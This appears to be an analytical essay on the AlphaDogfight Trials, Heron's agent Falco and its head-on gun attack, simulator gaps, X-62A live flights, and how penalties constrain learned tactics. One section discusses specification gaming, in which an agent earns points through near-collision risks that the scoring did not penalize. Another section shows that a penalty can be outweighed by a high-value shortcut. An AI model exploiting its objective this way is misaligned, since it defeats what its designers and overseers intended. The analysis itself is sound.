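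Heron began with soft actor-critic, the method that Lockheed Martin used, but its agents stopped improving. In February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization, which learns from recent fights and limits how far each update can change the policy, and restarted training almost from scratch. Darcey told Overt Defense that the old method had been holding the agents back. That method doesn't hold back every air-combat agent, since Lockheed Martin reached the final with it. Heron also had several months of experience when it restarted, which may have helped as much as the new method.

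Darcey said Falco's reward was based on the angle between the agent's nose and the target and on the distance to the target, with "some other things built off of that". These two terms resemble the rewards of Lockheed Martin's shooters, and neither depends on where the opponent's tail is. If the other terms didn't depend on it either, Falco had no more reason than the shooters to prefer an attack from behind. Heron has not published the full reward, so this is an inference.

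Falco trained against other agents in a league modeled on the one that Google's DeepMind laboratory had used for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In a question-and-answer session after the match, quoted by Tech Monitor, Bell said that the final agent had trained against 102 others with different rewards, network designs and flight patterns. According to The Decoder, they also had different ways of controlling the aircraft. An agent with that many different rivals needs a skill that works against most of them, such as accurate shooting.

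Darcey believes the head-on attack also emerged in the league, as a result of the growing number of draws. The agents had become so good at ordinary maneuvers that none could keep another in its sights for long. Heron kept the agents with the highest win rates, and those were the ones that shot on the first pass. This selection would favor the head-on pass even without an advantage in aim, since an agent that wins half its fights and loses the rest has a higher win rate than one that always draws. Once many agents in the league attacked head-on, aim would decide most fights, and training would keep improving it.

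Darcey says this is what Heron thinks happened, but the company has not shown win and draw rates from the league. The tournament results slightly support his account. Five of Lockheed Martin's 20 semifinal fights against PhysicsAI apparently ended without a kill, while none of its 20 fights against Heron in the final did.

The amount of training is also uncertain. *AI Versus Ace* reports that Falco had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience, but even at one minute each, that many dogfights would take more than 7,000 years. Darcey told Overt Defense that the 4 billion were time steps, which he thought were a tenth of a second long. That comes to 12.7 years, which is close to the published figure and consistent with an agent that adjusted its controls ten times a second. Darcey himself spoke of 31 years, which would require nearly 10 billion such steps,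 so he may have been counting training not included in the 4 billion.

Heron has not said how many fights the 12.7 years included. If every fight had lasted the full 300 seconds, there would have been about 1.3 million, and the true number must be higher because many ended early. The total is about 111,000 hours of dogfighting, roughly fifty times Banger's hours in the F-16.

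## Was the head-on attack forbidden, new or an artifact of the simulator?

Training rules forbade the head-on attack that Heron's agent Falco used, but only in practice flights. Human pilots had made similar attacks in the Second World War, though against bombers, which could not dodge as fighters can. It is harder to say whether the tactic was an artifact, meaning that it worked only because of a peculiarity of the simulator. The simulator left out several things that make a head-on pass difficult and dangerous.

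### What the training rules ban

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), published six weeks before the final, requires an attacker in practice combat to cease "any gun attack exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet slant range". Slant range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft, and aspect is the angle measured from the target's tail, so anything above 135 degrees is within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The gun in the trials reached only 3,000 feet, so a pilot who obeyed this rule could not have done any damage from the front.

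Pilots must also stay at least 500 feet apart in ordinary daytime practice and 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather. When two aircraft approach head-on, each must move to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one with its nose higher tries to pass above. Falco instead steered at its opponent until the last moment.

The Navy sets its limit at the same angle. The Naval Air Training Command tells student pilots to make no "forward-quarter gun attacks (45 degrees of the target's nose)" and to break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet. One of its briefing cards also prohibits gun attacks from the side, which Lockheed Martin's agent used against its human opponent. The U.S. Navy's *Introduction to ACM*, a training text on air combat maneuvering, already prohibited head-on gun attacks in 1998.

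The main reason for the ban is the risk of collision. Commander Colin Price, who led a Navy F/A-18 squadron, wrote in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that a mid-air collision is a serious danger when two aircraft attack each other head-on with guns. Breaking off at 1,000 feet is enough for a pilot who closes slowly from behind. But two jets closing at 1,600 feet per second cover that distance in 0.6 seconds, and in that time even an instant 9 G turn would move one of them less than 60 feet sideways. At the same speed, a pilot who gives up the attack at 9,000 feet has 5.6 seconds. The short time left at 1,000 feet may be why both services ban the head-on shot outright instead of just setting a minimum distance for it.

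The Center for Public Integrity gives debris as a second reason for the 500-foot rule. Debris is not much of a danger in training, because pilots fly with the gun empty or locked. It is a danger in war, but the rule doesn't apply there. The Air Force document covers training missions, and the Navy's textbook warns students that 500 feet may be the wrong distance from a real enemy. If the enemy has weapons that work from the front, a pilot who keeps that distance on a head-on pass may fly into the enemy's line of fire.

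Falco therefore broke no rule that applied to it. The ban still affected the match, because pilots can't practice a shot they aren't allowed to take. Price wrote that most aviators aren't in the habit of shooting on the way into a merge, and that it would be a low-probability shot even if they were. Banger, the human pilot, started the match flying as he would in practice, although nobody could get hurt in the simulator.

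### Who had seen it before

German fighter pilots attacked American bombers from the front because attacking from behind was so dangerous. According to FalkeEins (2026), a history blog, Egon Mayer was almost certainly the first to use this method. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Against Regensburg and Schweinfurt* quotes another German pilot, Anton Hackl, as saying that in the usual attack from behind, the bombers could shoot at the fighters between 1,000 and 400 meters, but the fighters could not shoot back. The bombers had fewer guns and little effective armor at the front, where four or five hits from a 20-millimeter cannon could bring one down.

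The two aircraft closed at nearly 500 miles per hour, which left time for a half-second burst from 500 yards. The pilot would stop firing at about 1,100 feet and have 1.5 seconds to get clear. Falco's passes in the trials were about twice as fast, and it was rewarded for firing its simulated gun until the range fell to 500 feet. According to FalkeEins, few German pilots could manage even the slower attack.

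A bomber in formation flies a steady course, while a fighter can dodge or point its own gun at the attacker. The German attacks are therefore a precedent for the head-on geometry and for taking a difficult shot now instead of making a long, dangerous approach from behind, but not for a duel in which both sides aim at each other. The Navy's ban does show that its instructors had thought of head-on gun attacks between fighters long before any program learned to make them.

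At least one company had seen the head-on attack and kept it, so "unanticipated" is too strong a word for the trials as a whole. Lockheed Martin's team could have predicted the attack, because it rewarded its two shooter policies equally for attacks from any side. According to Pope and colleagues, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays of the policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied. The team also found, "as expected", that the aggressive shooter did better than the other policies when a fight started head-to-head. Heron, by contrast, did not program the attack, and its vice president said only that it had emerged in training.

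The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose agent placed sixth, interviewed fighter pilots and tried to turn their advice into equations. The pilots said it was critical to get behind the opponent and stay there. In GTRI (2020), Eric Squires, one of the lead engineers, said GTRI's agent had learned behaviors that the team never taught it, and that he had expected aggressive maneuvers to be much harder to produce. Heron's agent then won by facing its opponents, which was not what the pilots had recommended. This doesn't prove that the pilots' advice held GTRI back, since Lockheed Martin also used advice from pilots and finished second.

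The accuracy of the shots seems to have surprised the people watching more than their direction did. Price explained that a pilot firing a gun has to judge the target's range, its plane of motion and how far ahead of it to aim, all at once. He estimated that a head-on merge leaves about three seconds to do this while also avoiding a collision. A pilot quoted by Scharre called such shots "almost impossible" for humans.

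Price counted 15 valid gun shots by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger. This is probably the source of Scharre's score of 15-0, and it is a simpler explanation than adding up the matches of three agents. Falco took 15 shots to get five kills, so the average shot took about a third of Banger's health. A perfect pass at 1,600 feet per second would have taken 78 percent, so either Falco's aim was well short of perfect or some of Banger's dodging worked.

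Other air-combat programs have also surprised people, though the examples are less striking. Pope and colleagues cite a Chinese simulation study by Sun and colleagues (2021), *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for air combat tactics emergence via self-play*, in which, as the title indicates, tactics emerged from agents fighting each other. These agents chose basic maneuvers such as climbing, turning and descending, then decided how to carry them out. Such agents can combine maneuvers in new ways, but they have less freedom than Falco, which moved the controls directly.

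In 2016, a program called ALPHA beat Gene Lee, a retired Air Force combat instructor, in simulated missile fights. Lee never scored a kill. In The Verge Today's *Ai pilot defeats human combat instructor in simulated air battles*, he said he was surprised by how aware and reactive ALPHA was and that it seemed to know his intentions. He didn't describe a tactic that pilots would never use.

### What the simulator left out

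Dan Javorsek, the DARPA program manager, told The Next Web that the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about". He said there had certainly been some peculiar behavior in the fights, and that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". He may have meant that a simulation contains only the difficulties its builders thought of, so a program that can handle those will look successful.

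The tactic could be an artifact of an error in the simulator, such as an aircraft that turns faster than a real one can. Nobody involved has described such an error, and Pope and colleagues write that experts generally consider the simulator's flight model very accurate. Two companies' agents found the same tactic, but this doesn't rule out an error, because both trained in the same simulator. Still, the scoring rules are enough to explain the tactic without one. The more serious question is how much of the tactic's success came from things the simulator omitted.

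The simulator's most important omission was probably uncertainty about the opponent's position. Because the firing cone was narrowest near the nose, small errors would matter most at close range, where the gun did the most damage. If an agent aimed exactly at a reported position 30 feet to one side of the true one, the target would leave the cone once it came within about 1,700 feet, and the agent would lose roughly three quarters of its potential damage. A short delay in the data would matter less, because in a head-on pass the opponent moves mostly along the line of sight.

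Price agreed that perfect information gave the agent a significant advantage, and he thought equally good data in a real fight was still some way off. For real aircraft, DARPA planned to have the two jets exchange their positions by data link, which an enemy would not do. Ryan Hefron, a later program manager, explained the plan in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*.

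ALPHA's victory over Lee is some evidence on the other side, because the program won every time even though both received sensor data with random noise and possible instrument failures. But those fights used missiles, which can correct their own course after launch. A gun has to be aimed correctly when it fires, so noise should hurt a head-on gun attack much more.

The simulated gun was unrealistic in ways that partly cancel out. Aiming was easier than in a real jet because the agent did not have to lead its target, but destroying the target often took longer. Even a perfect head-on pass at 1,600 feet per second would not destroy it, although the pass lasted longer than the one second of accurate tracking that the Navy counts as a kill in training.

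Damage was also instantaneous, and the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, which made head-on exchanges safer for the winner. Real shells take time to arrive, and those already in the air keep coming after the aircraft that fired them is destroyed. Falco often beat Lockheed Martin's agent with very little health left. In a real exchange, the loser's last shells might have destroyed Falco a moment later, making some of those wins double kills.

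The published rules had no penalty for a collision, and Price noted that an agent wouldn't devote any attention to self-preservation as it approached the merge. He listed freedom from physical limits as another advantage. In training, Price once sustained 9 G in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, then went home and took a nap. But Banger didn't face those physical limits in the trials either.

Heron's Ben Bell conceded to Sandboxx News that the competition's format put the human pilot at a disadvantage. In a post that The Next Web reproduced, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote that humans had no chance, because dogfighting is extremely rules-based and whoever can fly longest at the edge of the aircraft's abilities wins. She said she would be impressed when an AI could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants. Her explanation fits a long turning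 fight better than it fits kills at the merge, but she makes a fair broader point that the trials gave the agents the kind of well-defined problem that suits computers.

The simulator's formula gives a rough idea of how the tactic would change if the agent had to be more careful. Suppose the jets close at 1,600 feet per second, and the agent fires from 3,000 feet but turns away at 1,500. It would have nearly a second before the jets met, and an instant 9 G turn would move it about 125 feet to the side in that time. A perfect pass of this kind does only 36 percent as much damage as one that continues to 500 feet. A kill would take four passes instead of two, and the opponent would have more chances to win the turning fight between passes.

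Falco's version of the head-on attack, in which the jets passed within 100 feet of each other, therefore very likely depended on the simulator. A more cautious version might work in real flight as an occasional shot, but probably not as the main way to win. Retraining the agents in a simulator with noise and collisions would test this. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information among the changes they wanted to make to the simulator before moving to real aircraft. Squires of GTRI also thought the trials were a good place to test ideas, but that a gap remained between the simulator and live flight.

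Javorsek later drew a much stronger conclusion. In 2021 slides for the NDIA, a defense industry association, he cited the 5-0 result and called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to opponents who have it. He may turn out to be right, but five simulated fights with perfect information can't settle the question.

### Was it specification gaming?

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. An agent that won dogfights by crashing the opponent's software would be a clear example. Falco's attack is harder to classify because several groups set the objectives, and they did not all want the same thing.

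Lockheed Martin's team chose rewards that did not depend on the side of attack, watched how the trained agent fought, and entered it in the tournament, so the team can hardly have thought the head-on shot violated its intentions. Heron wanted to win and was happy with its winning agent.

APL, which built the simulator, could have copied the services' training rule by adding one condition so that shots from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose did no damage, but it didn't. DeMay and colleagues don't apply their warning about unintended behavior to Falco, and they credit its forward gun attacks with its success.

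None of these groups seems to have objected to the shot, so it is hard to call the shot itself specification gaming. The near-collisions are a better candidate. DARPA was interested in simulated dogfights because it wanted software that could eventually fly real aircraft, and nobody would want a real fighter to hold its course until it was 100 feet from another jet. If the scoring did not penalize collisions, an agent could earn points by taking a risk that would be serious in a real aircraft.

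However, Falco did break away at the last moment. Without knowing Heron's full reward function, we can't tell whether the agent was avoiding the other aircraft or just turning for the next pass once its gun had stopped doing damage.

### Scharre's case for fighting differently

Scharre thinks the unusual tactic is good news for the military that owns the agent. Game organizers often treat superhuman speed and precision as unfair, and programmers have slowed agents to human reaction times to make a contest more interesting. Armed forces have no reason to handicap their agents this way. "War isn't fair," Scharre writes, and a military will probably welcome an agent that can make a shot no human can.

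Scharre's argument relies on a pattern across several games, in which AI systems used strategies that expert players had not considered or could not carry out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that it estimated a human would play only once in 10,000 times. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the money in the pot. OpenAI's agents for the team computer game *Dota 2* attacked constantly and coordinated their attacks more precisely than human teams could, even with a 200-millisecond delay meant to match human reactions. Scharre's example from air combat is the head-on gun attack.

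The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo trained on the same game that it played against Lee, so a strange move that won in training was also a good move in the match. Falco trained and competed in a simulator, and a tactic that is superhuman there can be a bad idea in a real fight, where aircraft can collide. Somebody has to test Falco's tactics outside the environment where it learned them to know which parts of its advantage are real.

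Scharre recognizes a related problem, brittleness, in which agents often perform badly after small changes to the rules. OpenAI's final *Dota 2* agents won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games against people, but they played a restricted version of the game. Whenever the game's developer added characters or items, the researchers had to modify the model by hand, which they called "surgery". In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose a poor set of characters for the agents, which stuck to their familiar tactics and played badly. Scharre writes that weaknesses like these could be fatal in combat, where an enemy does not have to follow any rules.

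Lockheed Martin's team believes its agent lost the final partly because the aircraft had ten times as much health in training. Moving from a simulator to a real jet changes many more things than that one setting.

Scharre also points out that agents often settle for a mediocre strategy if it is easier to find than a good one. The head-on attack doesn't look like a case of this, because Heron says its agents discovered the attack only after they had become good at ordinary maneuvers. The attack is also easier to understand than many of AlphaGo's moves, since a pilot can see why it works. Scharre expects militaries to trust a clear advantage such as quicker reflexes more readily than a long-term plan that nobody understands.

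Price came to a similar view about the AI's precision, but he applied it to missiles rather than the gun. He wrote that the steps for firing a missile are not very different from those for firing the gun, and he was fairly confident that an AI with the same data could take a valid missile shot faster than he could. A missile shot also doesn't require the aircraft to pass within 100 feet of its target. Price was ready to have an AI help with the weapons in his cockpit, but he did not want to hand over the whole fight.

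## What happened when learned agents flew the X-62?

Learned agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, when several developers loaded their software into a test jet called the X-62A. In September 2023, agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during those dogfights. Officials say the agents broke no training rules, but they won't say who won. Nobody involved has publicly described a new dogfighting tactic.

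### A jet that imitates other jets

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It is also called VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. Since the 1990s, test pilots have used it to try out the handling of other aircraft. When the pilot moves the stick, a computer makes the jet respond as the simulated aircraft would.

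The X-62A was convenient for testing agents because an agent could send its commands to a computer that could already fly the jet. An upgrade in 2022 added the necessary hardware and software. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, says in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) that agents send commands as if they were controlling a simulated model of the jet. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, much as in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

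Shield AI, a defense company that bought Heron Systems in 2021, was one of the developers. The public accounts don't say whether any of its agents were developed from Falco, the Heron agent that won the trials.

A safety pilot on board could switch the agent off at any time, and the jet could do so automatically if it came close to any of more than 200 limits. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that such a handover can be "disconcerting", because things still look bad at first and then slowly get better. Gray said this system made every test point no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the agents were "completely unproven".

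### December 2022: a real jet against simulated opponents

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, shared by two programs. AFRL's agents practiced fighting opponents too far away to see, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program practiced dogfights. AFRL doesn't say how many of the flights included dogfights.

The agents maneuvered the real jet against simulated aircraft, using simulated weapons. This let the testers check, without risking a collision, whether an agent could control a real F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, the laboratory that had run the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA skipped the planned flights with small-scale aircraft, which saved at least a year.

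Ryan Hefron, DARPA's program manager, said the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He didn't say what they were. A second round of flights followed in April 2023, according to Defense News, and officials have said even less about it.

### September 2023: a human in the other jet

The first dogfights against a human-flown F-16 took place over two weeks in September 2023. The X-62A flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally in nose-to-nose engagements. The team began with defense to build up flight safety, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This order makes sense because the attacker, who is behind, has more control over how quickly the two jets close on each other, so the human pilot had most of that control while the agent defended.

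Kohler says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined closing speed, since it works out to 600 miles per hour for each jet, close to what a reporter observed in a later flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the jets flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, which may be a misreading of the same number.

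Falco had passed within 100 feet of its opponents in the simulator. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, two jets that are 2,000 feet apart have 1.1 seconds before they meet, whereas at 100 feet they have less than 0.06 seconds. The larger distance would also have made Falco's tactic much less effective. Under the damage formula from the trials, a perfectly aimed pass that stops at 2,000 feet does

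$$\int_{2000}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500} \cdot \frac{1}{v}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{200}{v}$$

This is 16 percent of the $1250/v$ from a pass that continues to 500 feet. If $v$ is 1,760 feet per second, an agent would need nine perfect passes to destroy its opponent.

The X-62A agents probably didn't attempt head-on gun attacks. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by TWZ, says there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. If those rules included the Air Force's ban on head-on gun attacks, the agents could fly toward the other F-16 and pass it, but not shoot on the way in. This is an inference, because officials haven't published the list of rules the agents had to follow. If it is correct, the flights never tested the tactic that made Falco famous.

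James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told reporters that the agents still showed "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). He gave no examples. Valpiani considers an agent trustworthy if it achieves the aims of the dogfight while complying with the norms that human pilots follow. By that definition, an agent may fly in a way no pilot would and still be trustworthy.

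The program made 21 test flights from December 2022 through September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights with human pilots, but Kohler and Defense News include the September flights in the total. Neither says how many flights involved a human opponent.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights, watching its systems and switching between agents. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch, but officials haven't said how often the automatic system disconnected an agent, if it ever did.

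### What the simulator had got wrong

Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in early simulations that lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". A real jet can bend or crack if it turns too hard at the wrong speed or weight. An agent that has never lost points for such turns has no reason to avoid them, so the developers added structural limits before the live flights. Some of the agents' early success may therefore have come from maneuvers that a real F-16 couldn't safely fly, though Hefron didn't say how much.

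Chris Graham, a machine learning engineer at Shield AI, gives the most specific public account of a dogfighting problem in flight. In the company's *Autonomy for the World*, Graham writes that pilots on early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots gave the engineers a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the opponent. The engineers built this into the training, and Graham reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

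Graham doesn't give the rule's numbers, but an invented version could limit an agent to closing a tenth of the remaining distance per second. At 3,000 feet it could close at up to 300 feet per second, and at 1,000 feet at up to 100. If the opponent holds its speed and course, the agent always has at least ten seconds before a collision, and it has time to steady its aim. Student pilots learn to control their approach for similar reasons.

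The rules of the trials had given agents good reasons to rush. Graham doesn't say whether Shield AI's agent trained under the same rules, so we can't be sure that its aggression had the same cause. But the aggression carried over from simulation into a real jet, and pilots considered it a fault.

The limits for live flight were also stricter than those in the trials. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the trials' hard deck, and at least 1,000 feet of separation from other aircraft. Before an agent could fly, the company expected it to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it started on offense and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on defense. Shield AI doesn't report how the agents scored against the human pilot.

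Graham concluded that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one", and Gray said that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". The test team fed flight data back into the simulator and trained the agents again.

### New software almost every day

AFRL reports that its team could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly it again within hours. Valpiani said engineers had uploaded changes while the jet was waiting to take off and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

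The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This count may reflect work on the software around the agents more than changes in how the agents fought. An agent's learned behavior is stored in the weights of a neural network, and retraining can change all of them without changing a line of code.

Training an agent from scratch took longer. Search reports that it could take teams in DARPA's program years, but that a joint team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a new type of neural network into live flight within six months.

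Frequent changes helped the team fix problems such as the rushed gun approach. But they also meant that the team tested many versions only briefly, and a safe flight by one version is only weak evidence about the next. Valpiani acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that there was also no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by a learned agent.

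### Kendall's flight

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on May 2, 2024, while agents fought another F-16. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour and subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity. The two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, which was half the closest distance reached the previous September and at the limit that Shield AI describes.

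The flight lasted about an hour and covered 10 or 12 situations, with three versions of the software. Kendall started each one by pressing a button on his stick. The U.S. Air Force says that neither he nor the safety pilot in the back seat touched the controls at any point, presumably apart from Kendall's button presses.

Kendall said the human opponent was very good and had two or three thousand hours of experience. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he called the result "roughly an even fight" and added that the agents would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Falco, by contrast, won 5-0 against Banger, who also had more than 2,000 hours. But the May 2024 contest was very different, because the aircraft fought for a chance to use either a gun or a short-range missile, and training rules restricted both sides.

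A dozen situations are also too few to measure the agents' skill. If they had won six of the twelve, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true win rate would have run from about 21 to 79 percent. The situations were also divided among three versions of the agents, so each version may have had only three or four.

### Who won the dogfights?

Officials declined to give the win-loss ratio for September 2023, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing, and that the purpose was to show the team could test agents safely in air combat. That is a reasonable description of the program's purpose, but the score would still be useful because Falco's win in the simulator left open how much of its advantage would remain in a real aircraft.

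Several people have nevertheless made claims about the results. In December 2023, Kendall said DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes him as saying "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether he meant the September flights or simulations, or how the test's structure affected the outcome. Five months later, after watching a fight from the cockpit, he described it as even.

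Kendall attributed the agents' wins to reaction time, saying the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something an AI does in a microsecond. Even if that's right, the jet still needs time to roll and turn, so the agent gains only the few tenths of a second that the human takes to react. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, the jets come about 500 feet closer in 0.3 seconds. That could matter a lot in a head-on pass and much less in a long turning fight.

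Copp reports that some versions of the AI tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. By then there had been only about two dozen similar flights. If the team tried many versions a few times each, some would have winning records by luck, even if none was better than the pilots.

Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, gave a much higher number in an interview that TWZ quotes, saying the company's agent won 99.9 percent of its engagements. A few dozen flights are far too few to establish a loss rate of about one in a thousand, so the figure must come mostly from simulation, where Shield AI runs millions of dogfights a day.

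Without the score, nobody outside the program can say whether learned agents are better or worse than experienced pilots in a real dogfight. Even with the win-loss ratio, we would need to know how many fights began with the agent behind the human or in front, what counted as a kill, and which version of the agent was flying. The most informative comparison would be between agents that had to follow the training rules and similar agents that didn't, in the same simulator, because it would show how much of Falco's success depended on shots that the rules forbid.

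### An odd way to turn left

The clearest public example of an unexpected maneuver by the X-62A comes from Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 to train agents to dodge missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the project was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI system had directly controlled the X-62A.

The project tested a way to prepare agents for the differences between a simulator and a real jet. Engineers trained the agents in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions. An agent trained this way is more likely to cope with the real world, provided that real conditions fall within the range it trained on. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents this way and moved the best ones through increasingly realistic simulators.

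At least five agents reached the final stage of about six flights in the fall of 2025. According to Aerospace America (2026), the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile until it escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The flights covered more than 100 test points.

Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But sometimes they did things a fighter pilot wouldn't necessarily recognize as missile evasion. James Wang, a flight test engineer who sat in the front seat, described a left turn by the agent. A pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn became a dive.

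This works because a banked aircraft can turn in either direction. Pulling curves its path toward the top of the cockpit, and pushing curves it toward the jet's belly. When the jet is banked right, its belly points down and to the left, so a push sends it that way. Pilots usually avoid hard pushes because people tolerate much less force in that direction and fighters are built to withstand less of it. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

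The agent couldn't feel discomfort, so unless its designers penalized the push, it had little reason to choose the more comfortable turn. Falco's head-on attack also came from an agent that didn't share a pilot's reasons for avoiding the maneuver. We don't know whether the push was a good idea, because Aerospace America doesn't say whether the agent escaped the missile that time. The push could just as well have been a quirk that training failed to remove.

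Wu, Wang and a Lockheed Martin manager all said that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. They were judging their own project, and they didn't publish figures on how closely the flights matched the simulations. Such figures may exist, because the students helped evaluate new software for monitoring that match.

### April 2026: finding the target with a sensor

In the dogfights against human pilots, the agents did not have to find their opponent. Search explains that an agent on the X-62A received data about the opponent from the other aircraft, not from sensors. That data might amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a real sensor can produce megabits per second, which software has to turn into an estimate of where the opponent is.

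The Air Force took a first step away from this arrangement in April 2026, with a program called Have Heat. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. An agent used the pod's live data to steer toward a T-38, a two-seat training jet. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*; D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The Air Force made the flights public on August 4.

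Real sensors don't give an agent perfect information. Search notes that an infrared sensor may lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. An agent that has always known exactly where its opponent is has never had to decide what to do when the opponent disappears. It could, for example, keep turning toward the last known position while the opponent goes somewhere else.

Distance is another problem. A single infrared sensor that only receives heat can measure the direction to a target well, but it doesn't measure the distance directly. One clue is how quickly the target moves across the sensor's view. For a target at distance $r$ that moves across the line of sight at speed $v_\perp$, the angle changes at a rate of

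$$\omega = \frac{v_\perp}{r}$$

A jet crossing at 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away moves across the sensor's view at about 5.7 degrees per second, and so does a jet crossing at 600 feet per second from 6,000 feet away. It is hard to tell the two apart from the sensor alone. The aircraft can change course and measure how the angle changes in response, but this takes time.

The method hardly works in a head-on pass, because the direction to the opponent barely changes and so gives almost no information about distance. The opponent looks hotter and larger as it approaches, but its apparent heat also depends on its engine and the angle of view. Falco always knew the exact distance and could break away at the last moment. An agent with only an infrared sensor would have to break away earlier or accept a greater risk of collision.

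The 27 intercepts show that an agent can fly a real jet toward a real target using a real sensor, but not that it could win a dogfight that way. An intercept only requires reaching a suitable position, which is easier than holding a narrow gun cone on an evading opponent. Neither Ryan nor D'Urso gives the number of failed attempts or says how hard the T-38 maneuvered.

*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that a parallel program in the same month, Have Holidays, installed another developer's agent and tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within set limits. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a PhantomStrike radar, which can measure distance and closing speed and so would help with the infrared sensor's main weakness. But Search warns that these measurements can also be ambiguous, and an enemy can try to jam the radar, so an agent using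 it will still have to act on information that may be wrong.

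## Can rules keep a learned tactic within what people intend?

Officials say the X-62A's agents broke no training rules, although Falco had flown within 100 feet of its opponents in simulation. Developers have four main ways to hold an agent to a rule such as "stay 500 feet away". They can deduct points during training, build a constraint into the training problem, add a separate system that overrides the agent in flight, or test the agent and retrain it when it breaks the rule. The override is the strongest when instruments can measure the limit, but none of these methods helps with a limit that nobody has been able to write down.

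Suppose an agent can get behind its opponent by coming within 500 feet of it for half a second, and this raises its chance of a kill from 50 to 70 percent. If a kill is worth 1 point, the move adds 0.2 points on average.

### A penalty puts a price on the rule

The simplest method subtracts $c$ points for every second the agent spends inside 500 feet. The shortcut then loses the agent $c/2$ points, so it still raises the expected score if $c$ is below 0.4. With $c = 1$, the agent loses 0.5 points and the shortcut is no longer worthwhile. But in some fights the same shortcut might raise the chance of a kill from 10 to 90 percent, and an agent that maximizes its expected score should still take it. A much larger penalty would prevent that too, but an agent early in training that keeps straying inside 500 feet may then learn to avoid its opponent altogether. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement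 Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that good penalty sizes can be hard to find and that penalties don't guarantee strict compliance.

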